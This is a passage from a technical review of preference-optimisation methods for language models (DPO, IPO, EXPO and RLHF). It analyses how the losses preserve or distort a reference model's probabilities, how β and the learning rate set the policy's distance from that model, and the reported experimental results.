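On the good prompt, the probability ratios are already correct, and DPO exaggerates them by multiplying them by the preference odds. On the bad prompt, the ideal policy gives the first and third responses equal probability, but the reference model makes the first three times as likely as the third. Labellers like these two responses equally, so their rewards are equal and DPO leaves the ratio between them at 3:1 for every β. Training changes only the second response's share, which was already correct.

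DPO therefore does worse than the reference model on the bad prompt as well. In total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), the reference model is 0.20 from the ideal, while DPO's optimum is 0.27 away at β = 1 and approaches 0.35 as β goes to zero. IPO and f-DPO have the same problem because they also keep the 3:1 ratio and lower the second response's probability. The theorem describes a trade-off between prompts, but in this experiment the existing losses harm both.

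Exact matches like the one on the good prompt are probably rare in real language models. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and compared how the reference model and a reward model divided probability between the two responses in each pair. The reference model's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were far more spread out. They suspect response length is the cause, because the probability of a response shrinks with every extra word. The good prompt is best read as a limiting case that isolates one effect.

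### What happens as β falls

β is supposed to control a compromise, so it is natural to ask which policies lie at the two ends of its range. Hu and colleagues define a strong and a weak interpolation criterion. Under both, the optimal policy must approach the reference model when β is at its upper end and move between the two extremes in the middle. They differ at the lower end. The strong criterion requires the policy to approach the preference-proportional policy, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) in the running example. The weak one requires it to put all its probability on the most preferred response, which is (1, 0, 0).

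DPO meets the weak criterion but fails the strong one, provided every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 (Proposition 3.4). (With one label per pair, it meets neither.) The reason is the factor exp(r/β). When one response has a higher reward than another, the ratio of their factors is exp(reward difference/β), which grows without limit as β approaches zero. When β is very large, every factor is close to one, so the policy stays close to the reference model. This applies when there is a single best response. If several tie, as on the bad prompt above, they share the probability in the proportions set by the reference model.

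By Proposition 3.5, IPO also meets the weak criterion but fails the strong one. This holds even when labels are unanimous, because IPO's rewards are bounded.

These are special cases of Theorem 3.6, which shows that no loss in the family meets the strong criterion. In the running example, the reference model favours A over C by two to one and labellers favour A by six to one, so the correct adjustment multiplies the odds by three. If the reference model had given A and C equal probability, the correct factor would be six. But a loss in the family sets the factor from the labels and β alone, and the labels are the same in both cases, so it applies the same factor to both. Only an infinite factor makes the result independent of the reference model, and an infinite factor leaves one response with no probability.

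The table shows the optimal probabilities of A, B and C for a reference model that assigns them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The values in the IPO column hold if the three pairs appear equally often in the data.

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.18 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.37, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.32, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.39, 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.12 |
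| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.81, 0.19, 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

As β varies, DPO's optimum passes near the ideal on its way to (1, 0, 0) but never reaches it, because no single β gets all the odds right. The odds of A over B are right at β = 1, those of A over C at about 1.6 and those of B over C at about 2.7. At β = 1.25 the optimum is (0.59, 0.34, 0.07), which many developers would accept. But they could not find that value of β without already knowing the ideal, and it would differ from prompt to prompt.

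Hu and colleagues ran this problem as an experiment. They drew labels for all three pairs from the ideal policy and trained a policy with one parameter per response. They trained for 1,000 passes through the data with DPO and IPO, and for 3,000 with f-DPO because it converged more slowly. All three methods put essentially all the probability on A at β = 0.00001 and stayed at the reference model at β = 100.

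The experiment is less artificial than its tiny β suggests. DPO's optimum still gives A 99.9% of the probability at β = 0.1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that practitioners commonly use values between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at β = 0.1, if the reference model is neutral between two choices, an 80% to 20% preference leads to a policy that produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Language models seldom train for long enough to reach such an optimum, so the figure indicates the direction of training rather than the usual result.

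### Where the behaviour comes from

In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues call these behaviours "underappreciated artifacts of the reparameterizations" that DPO and related methods depend on. If that were right, a developer could avoid the behaviours by going back to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

The calculation does not support this. Every DPO policy in the tables above also exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective J, and DPO's change of variables does not alter the maximiser. A reinforcement learner that knew the true rewards and maximised J perfectly would also move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) on the good prompt at β = 1, and would also put all its probability on A as β fell.

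The proof of Proposition 3.4 first takes the limit in the RLHF objective, then turns to DPO. In their 2024 version, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the two are equivalent. On the three-response problem at β = 0.1, they trained one policy with DPO and another on the KL-penalised objective with the optimal reward, and found a negligible difference between the policies. A gap appeared only when they trained both with weight decay, which penalises the size of the policy's values. Constraints on training can therefore make DPO and reinforcement learning produce different policies, but the results on preservation and interpolation concern training without such constraints.

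The preservation theorem also holds for J. At the maximum of J, the relative margin for a pair is the difference in reward divided by β, and under the Bradley-Terry model that difference depends only on the preference probability p. Two prompts with the same p therefore get the same relative margin, as in the proof for DPO. IPO's behaviour comes from a KL-penalised objective with win rates as rewards, and f-DPO's comes from an objective with a different divergence. Some other members of the family, such as an arbitrary GPO loss, may not correspond to any penalised objective, and for them the theorems describe the loss itself.

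Xiao and colleagues showed the same result for RLHF, without involving DPO. Even with a perfect reward model, RLHF's optimum matches the preference proportions only if β = 1 and the reference model gives every response equal probability. Replacing reverse KL with another f-divergence does not help, and generally introduces an error even under those conditions.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a difference of 0.1 in reward at β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum. If two responses have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β, as happened with the first and third responses on the bad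 prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed both effects by training small policies with reinforcement learning. When two answers were equally correct, the trained policy never came to favour the one that was unlikely under the reference model.

A Bayesian reading of the objective helps explain why the policy moves away from the reference model even when that model is ideal. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the reference model in KL-regularised training as a prior, the reward as new evidence and the optimum as the posterior. On the good prompt, the prior already reflects the labellers' preferences, but the objective treats the labels as independent evidence and so counts the same preferences twice.

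The objective can reach the ideal if the reward measures how the reference model differs from it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward that is positive for responses the reference model gives too little probability and negative for those it gives too much. For a target policy π*, such a reward is β log(π*/π_ref). In the running example at β = 1, A, B and C would have rewards of 0.41, −0.29 and −0.69, and the optimum would be exactly (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). On the good prompt, all three rewards would be zero and the policy would not change. But preference labels record how much people like each response, not what the reference model lacks, and both DPO and RLHF add this preference to whatever the reference model already favours.

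Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. The second account fits the running example better, because the optimum with no penalty is (1, 0, 0) and a larger β spreads the probability out. But Slocum and colleagues do identify a real limitation, which is that reverse KL combines a reward for variety with a pull towards the reference model, and β scales both together. A developer who raises β to get more varied responses also gets responses closer to the reference model, including its mistakes.

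### Highest reward or matching proportions

Since the behaviour belongs to the objective, whether it is a fault depends on what a developer wants from the policy.

The case for matching proportions is clearest when people disagree for good reasons. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. A model that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time misrepresents the range of opinion. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a policy that exaggerates every majority obscures the actual split.

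Variety can also be useful in tasks that don't involve opinions. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, a policy that always tries the first will fail repeatedly on a problem that needs the second. Hu and colleagues describe a case with two responses that people like almost equally and a third that they dislike. A policy that sampled responses in proportion to preferences would use both of the good ones, but reward maximisation drops one of them because of a negligible difference.

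The argument for maximising reward is based on the responses users get. According to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), a single solution under the Bradley-Terry model maximises the win rate against every possible distribution of opposing responses. In the running example, that solution is always to answer A, which beats a response from the reference model 64% of the time. The preference-proportional policy wins only 55% of the time, and it answers C one time in ten, although six people in seven would rather have A. By this standard, DPO's changes to both prompts are improvements. On the good prompt, average reward rises from −0.90 to −0.69. On the bad prompt, the worst response becomes less likely, and the 3:1 split between the two best does not lower average reward.

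Disagreement between raters may also be noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's data and that much of this is probably random error. In that case, exaggerating the majority's preference works like taking a vote, while a policy that matched the proportions would reproduce the errors. Their method gives the variety term a separate coefficient, which lets the policy match the proportions almost exactly. When they trained Mistral-7B with it, a setting between standard DPO and full proportionality worked best.

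A more basic difficulty is that proportions depend on how many responses there are. With only A, B and C, C gets a tenth of the probability. If there are 99 more responses as poor as C, the preference-proportional policy answers A less than 6% of the time. A language model can produce vastly more bad responses than good ones. Xiao and colleagues had this problem when they trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, to match a reward model's proportions over all possible text. Its perplexity, which is usually low for fluent text, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. They had to restrict the matching to responses that the reference model considered reasonably likely, and penalise departures from the reference model on everything else.

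The restricted version came closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did. The KL divergence between the language model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's was 1.57 for the restricted version and 2.23 for RLHF on Llama-2-7B, and 0.68 and 1.16 on OPT-1.3B. Proportional responses are therefore a workable aim for a language model, but only among responses that something else, here the reference model, has already screened as sensible.

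Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of the strong criterion may depend on the application. If an application needs proportional responses, neither tuning β with any loss in the family nor returning to standard RLHF will produce them.

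## EXPO: writing the penalty as a separate term

In DPO, IPO and their relatives, the labels determine only how far the policy moves from the reference model. Hu and colleagues propose explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), in which the labels determine the policy's odds directly and the reference model enters the loss separately. They first published EXPO's compositional loss in 2024 under the name TYPO ("tame your preference optimization") and added a regression loss in 2025.

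### The compositional loss

Any policy implies a preference between two responses. If it gives one response a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, its odds are two to one, the same as if two labellers in three favoured the first. The policy's pair probability is

p_π(y₁ beats y₂) = π(y₁|x) / [π(y₁|x) + π(y₂|x)].

Let p* be the share of labellers who really prefer y₁. Under the preference-proportional policy, p_π equals p* for every pair, so the loss should penalise the difference between them. Hu and colleagues use the KL divergence from p* to p_π, which apart from a constant is

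−p* log p_π(y₁ beats y₂) − (1 − p*) log p_π(y₂ beats y₁).

Nobody knows p*, but a share p* of the labels favours y₁ and the rest favour y₂. Averaging −log p_π(y_w beats y_l) over the labels therefore gives the same expression. Written out for one label and with the penalty added, the compositional loss is

log[1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)] + λ · KL(π_ref || π).

The first term equals −log σ(policy margin), which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the reference margin removed. Only the second term anchors the policy to the reference model.

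EXPO's penalty term is a forward KL, whereas RLHF and DPO start from reverse KL. The choice is mostly practical, because estimating reverse KL requires new samples from the policy throughout training. Forward KL equals a constant minus the average of log π(y|x) over the reference model's responses, so minimising it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on those responses. Developers can generate them in advance, including for prompts that have no preference labels. Hu and colleagues mention reverse KL with reinforcement learning as an alternative but do not try it.

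*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) says that developers rarely use forward KL at scale because its estimates are unstable and have high variance. In the 2024 experiments, Hu and colleagues sampled one response per prompt. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they considered only the 60 most likely candidates, and among those only the top ones that together held 80% of the probability. The penalty therefore pulled the policy towards a narrower distribution than the reference model's.

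### The regression loss

The second loss sets a target for each pair, a weighted average of what the reference model implies and what labellers prefer:

( p_π − [λ p_ref + (1 − λ) p*] )².

Here p_ref is the reference model's pair probability and λ lies between 0 and 1. The target again contains the unknown p*, and Hu and colleagues show that the observed label can replace it. The loss they train with is

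( p_π(y_w beats y_l) − [λ p_ref(y_w beats y_l) + 1 − λ] )².

This works because a squared error averaged over several targets is smallest at their mean. Written as the probability that y₁ wins, the target is λp_ref + (1 − λ) when the label favours y₁ and λp_ref when it favours y₂. A share p* of the labels favours y₁, so the mean target is λp_ref + (1 − λ)p*. The two versions of the loss differ only by (1 − λ)² p*(1 − p*), which does not depend on the policy.

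Suppose two out of three labellers prefer A to B, the reference model is neutral and λ = 0.5. Each label for A sets a target of 0.75, and each label for B a target of 0.25. The mean target is 0.583, halfway between the reference model's 1/2 and the labellers' 2/3.

The substitution depends on working with probabilities, because an IPO-style loss that averaged log odds would need the log odds of p*, and a single label has infinite log odds. Hu and colleagues also argue that IPO training can be unstable because the reference margin and the target 1/(2β) can both be very large, whereas every quantity in EXPO's regression loss lies between 0 and 1.

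### The preservation and interpolation tests

On a good prompt, where the reference model already matches the preferences, the reference model minimises both parts of the compositional loss. Because p_ref equals p* on such a prompt, the target of the regression loss is p* for every λ. Neither loss pulls the policy away from the reference model on good prompts, however small λ is, but both can still change the policy on other prompts.

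On the bad prompt of the preservation test, DPO keeps the reference model's 3:1 ratio between two responses that labellers like equally. With λ = 0.5, the regression loss has a target probability of 0.625 for the response the reference model favours, or odds of 5:3, and the target approaches even odds as λ falls.

Both losses also meet the strong interpolation criterion. As λ goes to zero, the optimum depends only on the preferences, and at the other end of its range, it depends only on the reference model. The table gives the optimal probabilities of A, B and C in the running example when the three pairs are equally common in the data.

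| Compositional loss | | Regression loss | |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ → 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | λ = 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.57, 0.32, 0.11 | λ = 0.1 | 0.58, 0.31, 0.11 |
| λ = 1 | 0.47, 0.38, 0.15 | λ = 0.5 | 0.49, 0.36, 0.15 |
| λ = 10 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.19 | λ = 0.9 | 0.42, 0.39, 0.19 |
| λ → ∞ | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | λ = 1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |

At intermediate values of λ, the regression loss has slightly inconsistent targets, so no policy can match them all exactly. At λ = 0.5 the targets correspond to odds of 1.4 for A over B, 2.43 for B over C and 3.2 for A over C. In any policy the first two odds must multiply to give the third, but 1.4 × 2.43 is 3.4. The optimum in the table is the best compromise, and its pair probabilities are all within 0.005 of their targets, so the conflict is harmless with only three responses.

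The experimental results matched the theory. In the interpolation test, the compositional loss converged near (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) at λ = 0.00001 and stayed at the reference model at λ = 100. It also passed the preservation test over a broad range of λ. Hu and colleagues report that the regression loss converged similarly.

Another claimed advantage of EXPO is that its derivation does not rest on an equivalence with RLHF, so early stopping or weight decay cannot break it. This is correct, but the guarantees on preservation and interpolation still apply only to the exact minimum of the loss. If training stops short of that minimum, or the model cannot represent it, the resulting policy need not have either property.

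### EXPO with one label per pair

When each pair has one label, the regression loss still has a finite target, but DPO does not. If λ = 0.2 and the reference model is neutral, the target is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9, which corresponds to a policy margin of about 2.2. Even if the reference model is almost certain to favour the rejected response, the target is about 0.8.

However, preservation of the reference model's correct preferences gets worse. Suppose the reference model correctly gives A over B a pair probability of 2/3. A single label for A moves the target to 0.93, and a single label for B moves it to 0.13. A policy flexible enough to fit every label would move away from the correct probability in both cases. Preservation then depends on the network producing similar outputs for similar prompts, so that their labels average out.

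Like IPO, the regression loss leaves responses outside the pair unconstrained, because it has no separate penalty. If the only label puts A above B and the reference model is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), λ = 0.2 sets a target of 0.9 for A's share of the pair's probability. The policies (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) and (0.009, 0.001, 0.99) both reach it exactly.

The compositional loss does better here. With the same label and λ = 0.05, its optimum is about (0.785, 0.015, 0.20), so C keeps its reference probability. In general, the optimum for a single labelled pair moves probability from the rejected response to the chosen one and leaves every other response at its reference probability, provided that the policy can take any form and the forward KL is exact.

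How far it moves depends on how likely the reference model was to write the rejected response. When the pair holds only a tiny part of the total probability, the rejected response's optimal share of the pair's probability is roughly λ times its reference probability. If a long response has a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ and λ = 0.05, the optimal odds against it are about 2 × 10³¹ to one, which is finite but extreme. If the forward KL is estimated from one fixed sample per prompt, the odds are no longer bounded. The rejected response is almost never the sampled one, so the policy can send its probability to zero without raising the estimated penalty.

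Forward KL also only weakly penalises the policy for generating text that the reference model would not. If the policy moves a tenth of its probability to such text and scales everything else down evenly, the forward KL is only 0.105, which adds 0.005 to the loss at λ = 0.05. The reverse KL for the same shift is about 4.3 if the reference model's total probability for that text is 10⁻²⁰.

The two losses also weight pairs differently. The table shows how strongly each one pushes up the policy margin at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference model and the forward KL has no gradient.

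| Reference margin | DPO, β = 0.1 | Compositional EXPO | Regression EXPO, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.00007 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.000000003 |

DPO gives equal weight to every pair. The compositional loss gives most weight to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly and very little to those it already ranks correctly. The regression loss gives weight mainly to pairs where the reference model rates the two responses about equally likely, because p_π barely changes with the margin when p_π is close to 0 or 1. This drawback comes from keeping every quantity bounded. It could matter a good deal for whole responses, because small differences in the probability of each token can add up to a large margin.

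### Results with language models

Hu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Pythia 2.8B. They fine-tuned it for two epochs (passes through the data) on the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They then trained DPO, IPO and both EXPO losses from that reference model for one epoch each, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 40. The coefficient was 0.1 for DPO and IPO, 0.05 for compositional EXPO and 0.2 for regression EXPO. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set, judging both helpfulness and harmlessness.

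Both versions of EXPO had clearly higher win rates than DPO and IPO. They also beat KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and SimPO, which uses no reference model. EXPO also did better in a second comparison on the IMDb film reviews.

These comparisons leave the role of the penalty unclear. DPO and IPO used a coefficient of 0.1 on both datasets, while EXPO's coefficient varied and, for the regression loss, fell from 0.2 on the dialogue data to 0.01 on the film reviews. At λ = 0.01, a pair on which the reference model is neutral has a target of 0.995, so the reference model barely affects the target. Starting from the reference model and stopping after one epoch probably did more than the penalty to keep the policy close to that model. Hu and colleagues did not report KL divergences, so it is impossible to tell whether EXPO gave better answers at the same distance from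 the reference model or moved a different distance.

They found that raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 made little difference on the dialogue data. At the start of training, this change multiplies the gradient for every pair by 5/8, and the Adam optimiser they used largely cancels such uniform rescaling, which may explain the result.

If EXPO targets a less concentrated policy, its answers should vary more. Hu and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each prompt in the dialogue test set and measured their variety in several ways. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 measure the proportion of single words and two-word sequences that are different.

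| Measure of variety | DPO | Compositional EXPO | Regression EXPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token (higher is more varied) | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Distinct-1 (higher is more varied) | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

EXPO scores modestly better on every measure. The comparison omits the reference model, so the figures do not show how much variety each method removed. They also do not measure whether responses appear in proportion to preferences. A DPO model trained with a larger β might show the same gain.

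The AlpacaEval 2 comparison in which DPO did better than IPO also included Llama-3-8B trained with the regression loss, using λ = 0.2 and the same learning rate as DPO. Hu and colleagues did not report results for the compositional loss in that comparison.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| DPO | 14.6 | 16.7 |
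| EXPO, regression | 14.6 | 20.3 |

The raw win rates of EXPO and DPO differ by 0.02 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about 1.2 points expected with 805 prompts. EXPO's whole advantage comes from the length correction, which suggests that it won about as often as DPO with shorter answers. That would be a real benefit, since judges tend to favour long answers. The DPO baseline is also stronger here than in the Pythia comparison, because its settings were already tuned. However, Hu and colleagues report one figure per method and no repeat runs. The result also comes from the version of EXPO without a separate penalty, so it provides little evidence on whether a separate penalty helps.

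*RePO* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) reports that a simple ReLU-based loss, max(0, z), can produce useful alignment without any explicit regularisation term. The paper did not test EXPO, but its finding is a reason to be cautious about attributing a high win rate to the form of the penalty.

### Preference odds and response length

Hu and colleagues chose the preference-proportional policy because it is the only policy whose pair probabilities match Bradley-Terry preferences exactly. Xiao and colleagues reach the same target with reinforcement learning by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y|x). The average of this bonus is the policy's entropy, and the optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r). *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also treats alignment as learning a target distribution from preferences. It considers whether tying preference odds to the target model's probabilities is too strong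 an assumption, and defends the link because it makes the paper's guarantees possible.

The assumption has an awkward consequence for whole responses. Take two answers that people like equally, one of 10 tokens and one of 100, where each token has a probability of about one half under the reference model. The reference model then gives the short answer about 10²⁷ times the probability of the long one. A preference-proportional policy must make them equally likely, so each token of the long answer would need a probability of about 0.93. DPO would leave the ratio unchanged, since the labels are evenly split. With regression EXPO at λ = 0.2, the target for the short answer is 0.6, so the optimal odds fall from 10²⁷ to 1.5.

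A model that treated each long answer as equally likely as each short one would give nearly all long responses, because there are vastly more long texts than short ones. The trained EXPO model shows no sign of this problem in the AlpacaEval results, probably because brief training with small gradients never brings it near the optimum. The pairs also usually come from the reference model, so they seldom include nonsense. But if the trained model is far from the optimum, the properties of the optimum, which are the main theoretical argument for EXPO, explain little about how well the model performs.

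Length normalisation, which Hu and colleagues mention as a possible addition, would ease the problem by dividing log-probabilities by response length. But the policy's actual probabilities would then no longer match the preference odds, and EXPO was designed to make them match.

*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using a different target, the distribution of preferred responses in the data. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, a response's probability under this target is its reference probability times twice its win rate against the reference model. In the running example, this gives (0.51, 0.39, 0.10). This target can at most double a response's reference probability, and it keeps the reference model's ratio between two answers with equal win rates, whatever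 their lengths. The doubling limit also prevents large corrections, so a good answer that the reference model almost never writes stays rare.

### Offline training and independent tests

Like DPO, EXPO trains on a fixed dataset, and several studies have found that methods that sample from the current policy do better. Hu and colleagues reply that those studies mostly tested DPO and its relatives, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap. One criticism of DPO is that it cannot use unlabelled prompts, but the compositional loss can. Hu and colleagues add that researchers who favour online training often recommend an online form of DPO, where EXPO could replace DPO. Offline training is also simpler and suits projects with limited computing power.

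The last point is sound, but the claim about narrowing the gap is still a conjecture, because Hu and colleagues did not compare EXPO with any online method. Using unlabelled prompts does not fully answer the criticism either. The compositional loss trains on the reference model's responses to those prompts, so it provides no information about errors that only the new policy makes.

No independent replication of the experiments seems to have appeared. In a student course report, *From Implicit Rewards to Explicit Objectives for Human Preference Alignment*, Kim, Sakanaveeti and Dimou interpret the published plots without rerunning the experiments. They find EXPO attractive where varied output is desirable, but note that the experiments rely on GPT-4 as judge and use deliberately simple synthetic problems. A more informative test would train policies with DPO and both EXPO losses over a range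 of coefficients, measure reverse KL from each policy's own samples, and compare quality at equal KL.

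## How β and the learning rate set the distance from the reference model

With one label per pair, the policies that minimise the DPO loss can be unrelated to the reference model. Trained policies usually stay fairly close to it, though, because training starts there and stops long before reaching a minimum. How far the policy moves depends on the size and number of training steps, and β affects both the size of those steps and the shape of the loss.

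### What constraints do to the optimum

Real training always restricts the policy. A network has limited capacity, weight decay keeps its parameters small, and early stopping excludes policies that take too many steps to reach. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that such constraints obscure the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. Hu and colleagues had already stated as a theorem in 2024 that, within a restricted set of policies, the best policy under the DPO loss can differ from the best under the KL-penalised objective J, even when J uses the true reward.

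The proof uses a case in which the two objectives are easy to compare. Each prompt has two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2, and β is 1. The preference-proportional policy π* then also maximises J. Apart from constants, maximising J means minimising KL(π || π*), which averages over the trained policy's responses. Minimising the DPO loss means minimising KL(π* || π), which averages over the responses of π*. Both divergences are zero when π equals π*, so an unrestricted policy reaches π* under either objective. When the policy cannot reach π*, the two objectives measure its distance from π* differently.

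Suppose the network cannot tell two prompts apart, so it must give the first response the same probability on both. The ideal probabilities are 0.99 on one prompt and 0.4 on the other. DPO gives their average, about 0.70, which matches the average label. Maximising J averages the log odds instead and gives 0.89, because the large difference in reward on one prompt outweighs the small difference on the other. This probability yields the most reward net of the penalty. The counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues, which uses a one-parameter policy, has a similar cause.

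When Hu and colleagues strengthened the weight decay in their experiment, the gap between the two trained policies grew considerably. The theorem shows only that the optima can differ, not by how much or which policy is better. But if early stopping is what keeps a DPO policy near the reference model, the derivation from J cannot explain why DPO works, and we have to study the loss together with the training procedure.

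### DPO without RLHF

Kong and colleagues look for an account of DPO that survives such constraints. Apart from a constant, the DPO loss on a pair equals

log(γ + u), where u = [π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)]^β and γ = [π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]^β.

Training pushes u towards zero. The curve is concave, so it is steepest near zero and flattens further out. Penalties with this shape are common in compressive sensing, the recovery of signals from few measurements, because they favour solutions with many values at zero and tolerate a few large ones. There, γ represents the noise level. A small γ bends the curve sharply, while a large γ makes it almost straight, which helps the search avoid bad local minima when the data are noisy. In DPO, γ is large when the reference model favours the rejected response, so a poor reference model straightens the curve as noisy data would in compressive sensing.

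Hu and colleagues also derive the loss from a simple statistical model. They treat the square roots of u and γ as two draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance that can differ between pairs. The maximum-likelihood variance is (u + γ)/2, and substituting it into the negative log-likelihood gives log(γ + u) again. They want to show that quite different assumptions can lead to the same loss, so what matters is how the loss behaves in training. They do not believe that preferences are normally distributed.

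The comparison with noise is weaker under early stopping. The DPO loss is the same function of the relative margin Δ for every pair, and at the start of training its gradient with respect to Δ is also the same for every pair. The reference-dependent curvature matters when a constraint restricts the policy's own odds. Early stopping mostly restricts how far the policy moves from its starting point, which is closer to a limit on Δ, so much of the adaptation disappears.

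### β as a step size

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) examines two effects of β on training. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). The β inside σ determines the margin at which the gradient fades, while the β in front multiplies the whole gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient, so at the start of training, halving β has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Kruzhilov measured the initial gradient at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01 and found it proportional to β to within about 2%.

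A simple model shows what this does to the final margin. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for the combined effect of noise in the gradients, a declining learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1).

The push is strongest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is at most 2τ, the push never exceeds the tolerance τ, so the model predicts no movement. With τ = 0.0006, this happens at β = 0.001. The predicted margin is about 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. It peaks at 464 when β is about 4.6τ, or 0.0028 here.

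The policy can stay near the reference model for two reasons. With a very small β, the updates are too small to move it far. With a large β, the policy moves quickly at first, but the updates shrink while the margin is still small. The usual description of β as the strength of a KL penalty fits only the second case.

### The HelpSteer3 experiment

Kruzhilov tested the prediction on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter language model, using about 36,000 preference pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset. Training used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and ran SGD for six epochs with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 24. To estimate reverse KL, Kruzhilov sampled eight responses from the trained policy for each of 256 validation prompts.

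The main comparison averaged five random seeds for each of four values of β. Reverse KL per token was close to zero at β = 0.0005, 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. A wider sweep covered more values of β, mostly with two to five seeds each. The table lists the sweep's results beside the margins that the formula predicts for τ = 0.0006.

| β | Predicted Δ | Mean Δ on validation pairs | Reverse KL per token |
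|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

Over a 300-token response, a KL of 0.83 per token adds up to about 250, and a KL of 0.02 per token adds up to about 6.

The formula matches the shape of the measured curve but not its height. Kruzhilov presents the predicted margin as a ceiling for a single pair, and the measured averages are well below it. But at β = 0.002, where the predicted ceiling is 424, one validation pair in twenty had a margin above roughly 600. This may be partly because training on one pair also changes the margins of others, which the formula leaves out. The value of τ comes from the same sweep, so the position of the peak is not an independent prediction.

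The policy still moves slightly away from the reference model in the "dead zone" at small β, with a KL of 0.35 at β = 0.001. A limited number of training steps would explain this small movement without assuming a tolerance. While βΔ is small, the push stays close to β/2, so the margin after a fixed number of steps rises with β, and a policy trained with a small β moves slowly.

Above about β = 0.003, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as expected. Most published values of β are in that range, so the result matters most to someone who lowers β far to weaken the penalty and finds that the policy has barely changed.

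### Equal losses at different distances

The loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, so a loss curve does not directly show how far the policy has moved. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313.

Whole training runs can coincide in the same way. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with two settings of β and the learning rate that had the same product. The table gives averages over four seeds, with losses and KL measured after six epochs.

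| | β = 0.01, learning rate 10⁻³ | β = 0.02, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| Reverse KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

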